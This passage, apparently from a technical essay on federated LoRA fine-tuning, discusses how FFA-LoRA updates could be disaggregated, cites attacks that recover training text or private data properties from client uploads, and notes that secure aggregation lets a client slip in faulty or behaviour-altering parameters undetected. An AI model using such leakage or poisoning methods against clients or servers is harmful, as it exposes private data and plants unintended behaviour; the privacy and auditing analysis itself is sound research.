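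FFA-LoRA avoids this problem because it multiplies every client's change in B by the same A₀ in every round. Even the differences between merged FFA-LoRA models are plain sums of client changes. FFA-LoRA is therefore probably the easiest to disaggregate of the schemes that can use masked factors, though nobody appears to have tried disaggregation on federated LoRA.

### Protecting clients and reviewing them

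The case for hiding uploads rests on experiments that measured leaks. In Liu and colleagues' test without protection, DAGER recovered most of the training text from a batch of four, with a word-overlap score of 90. DAGER works on gradients, and Liu and colleagues consider attacks on fully trained parameters much less accurate for large models, so an upload after many local steps probably reveals less. Summing also hides broader facts about a client's data. Lam and colleagues tested whether a server could tell that a client's photos included many people of a particular race. Accuracy fell quickly as they added more users to the sum, but stayed high when they first separated the sum into individual updates. A hospital or bank has good reason not to let a server run such tests on its uploads.

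Hiding uploads also prevents the server from checking what each client contributed. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that under secure aggregation, a client can submit faulty parameters and the server may not detect them by testing the combined model. A client may do this without malice, by training on mislabelled data or on data that teaches the model a behaviour nobody intended. The server might find signs of the problem in the aggregate but be unable to tell which client it came from.

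Smaller groups would make each sum easier to interpret, but for the same reason they would protect each client less. A client can also compare its own weights before and after training and report what it finds without revealing its upload. The server would have to trust that report, because the masks prevent the server from checking it against the client's weights.
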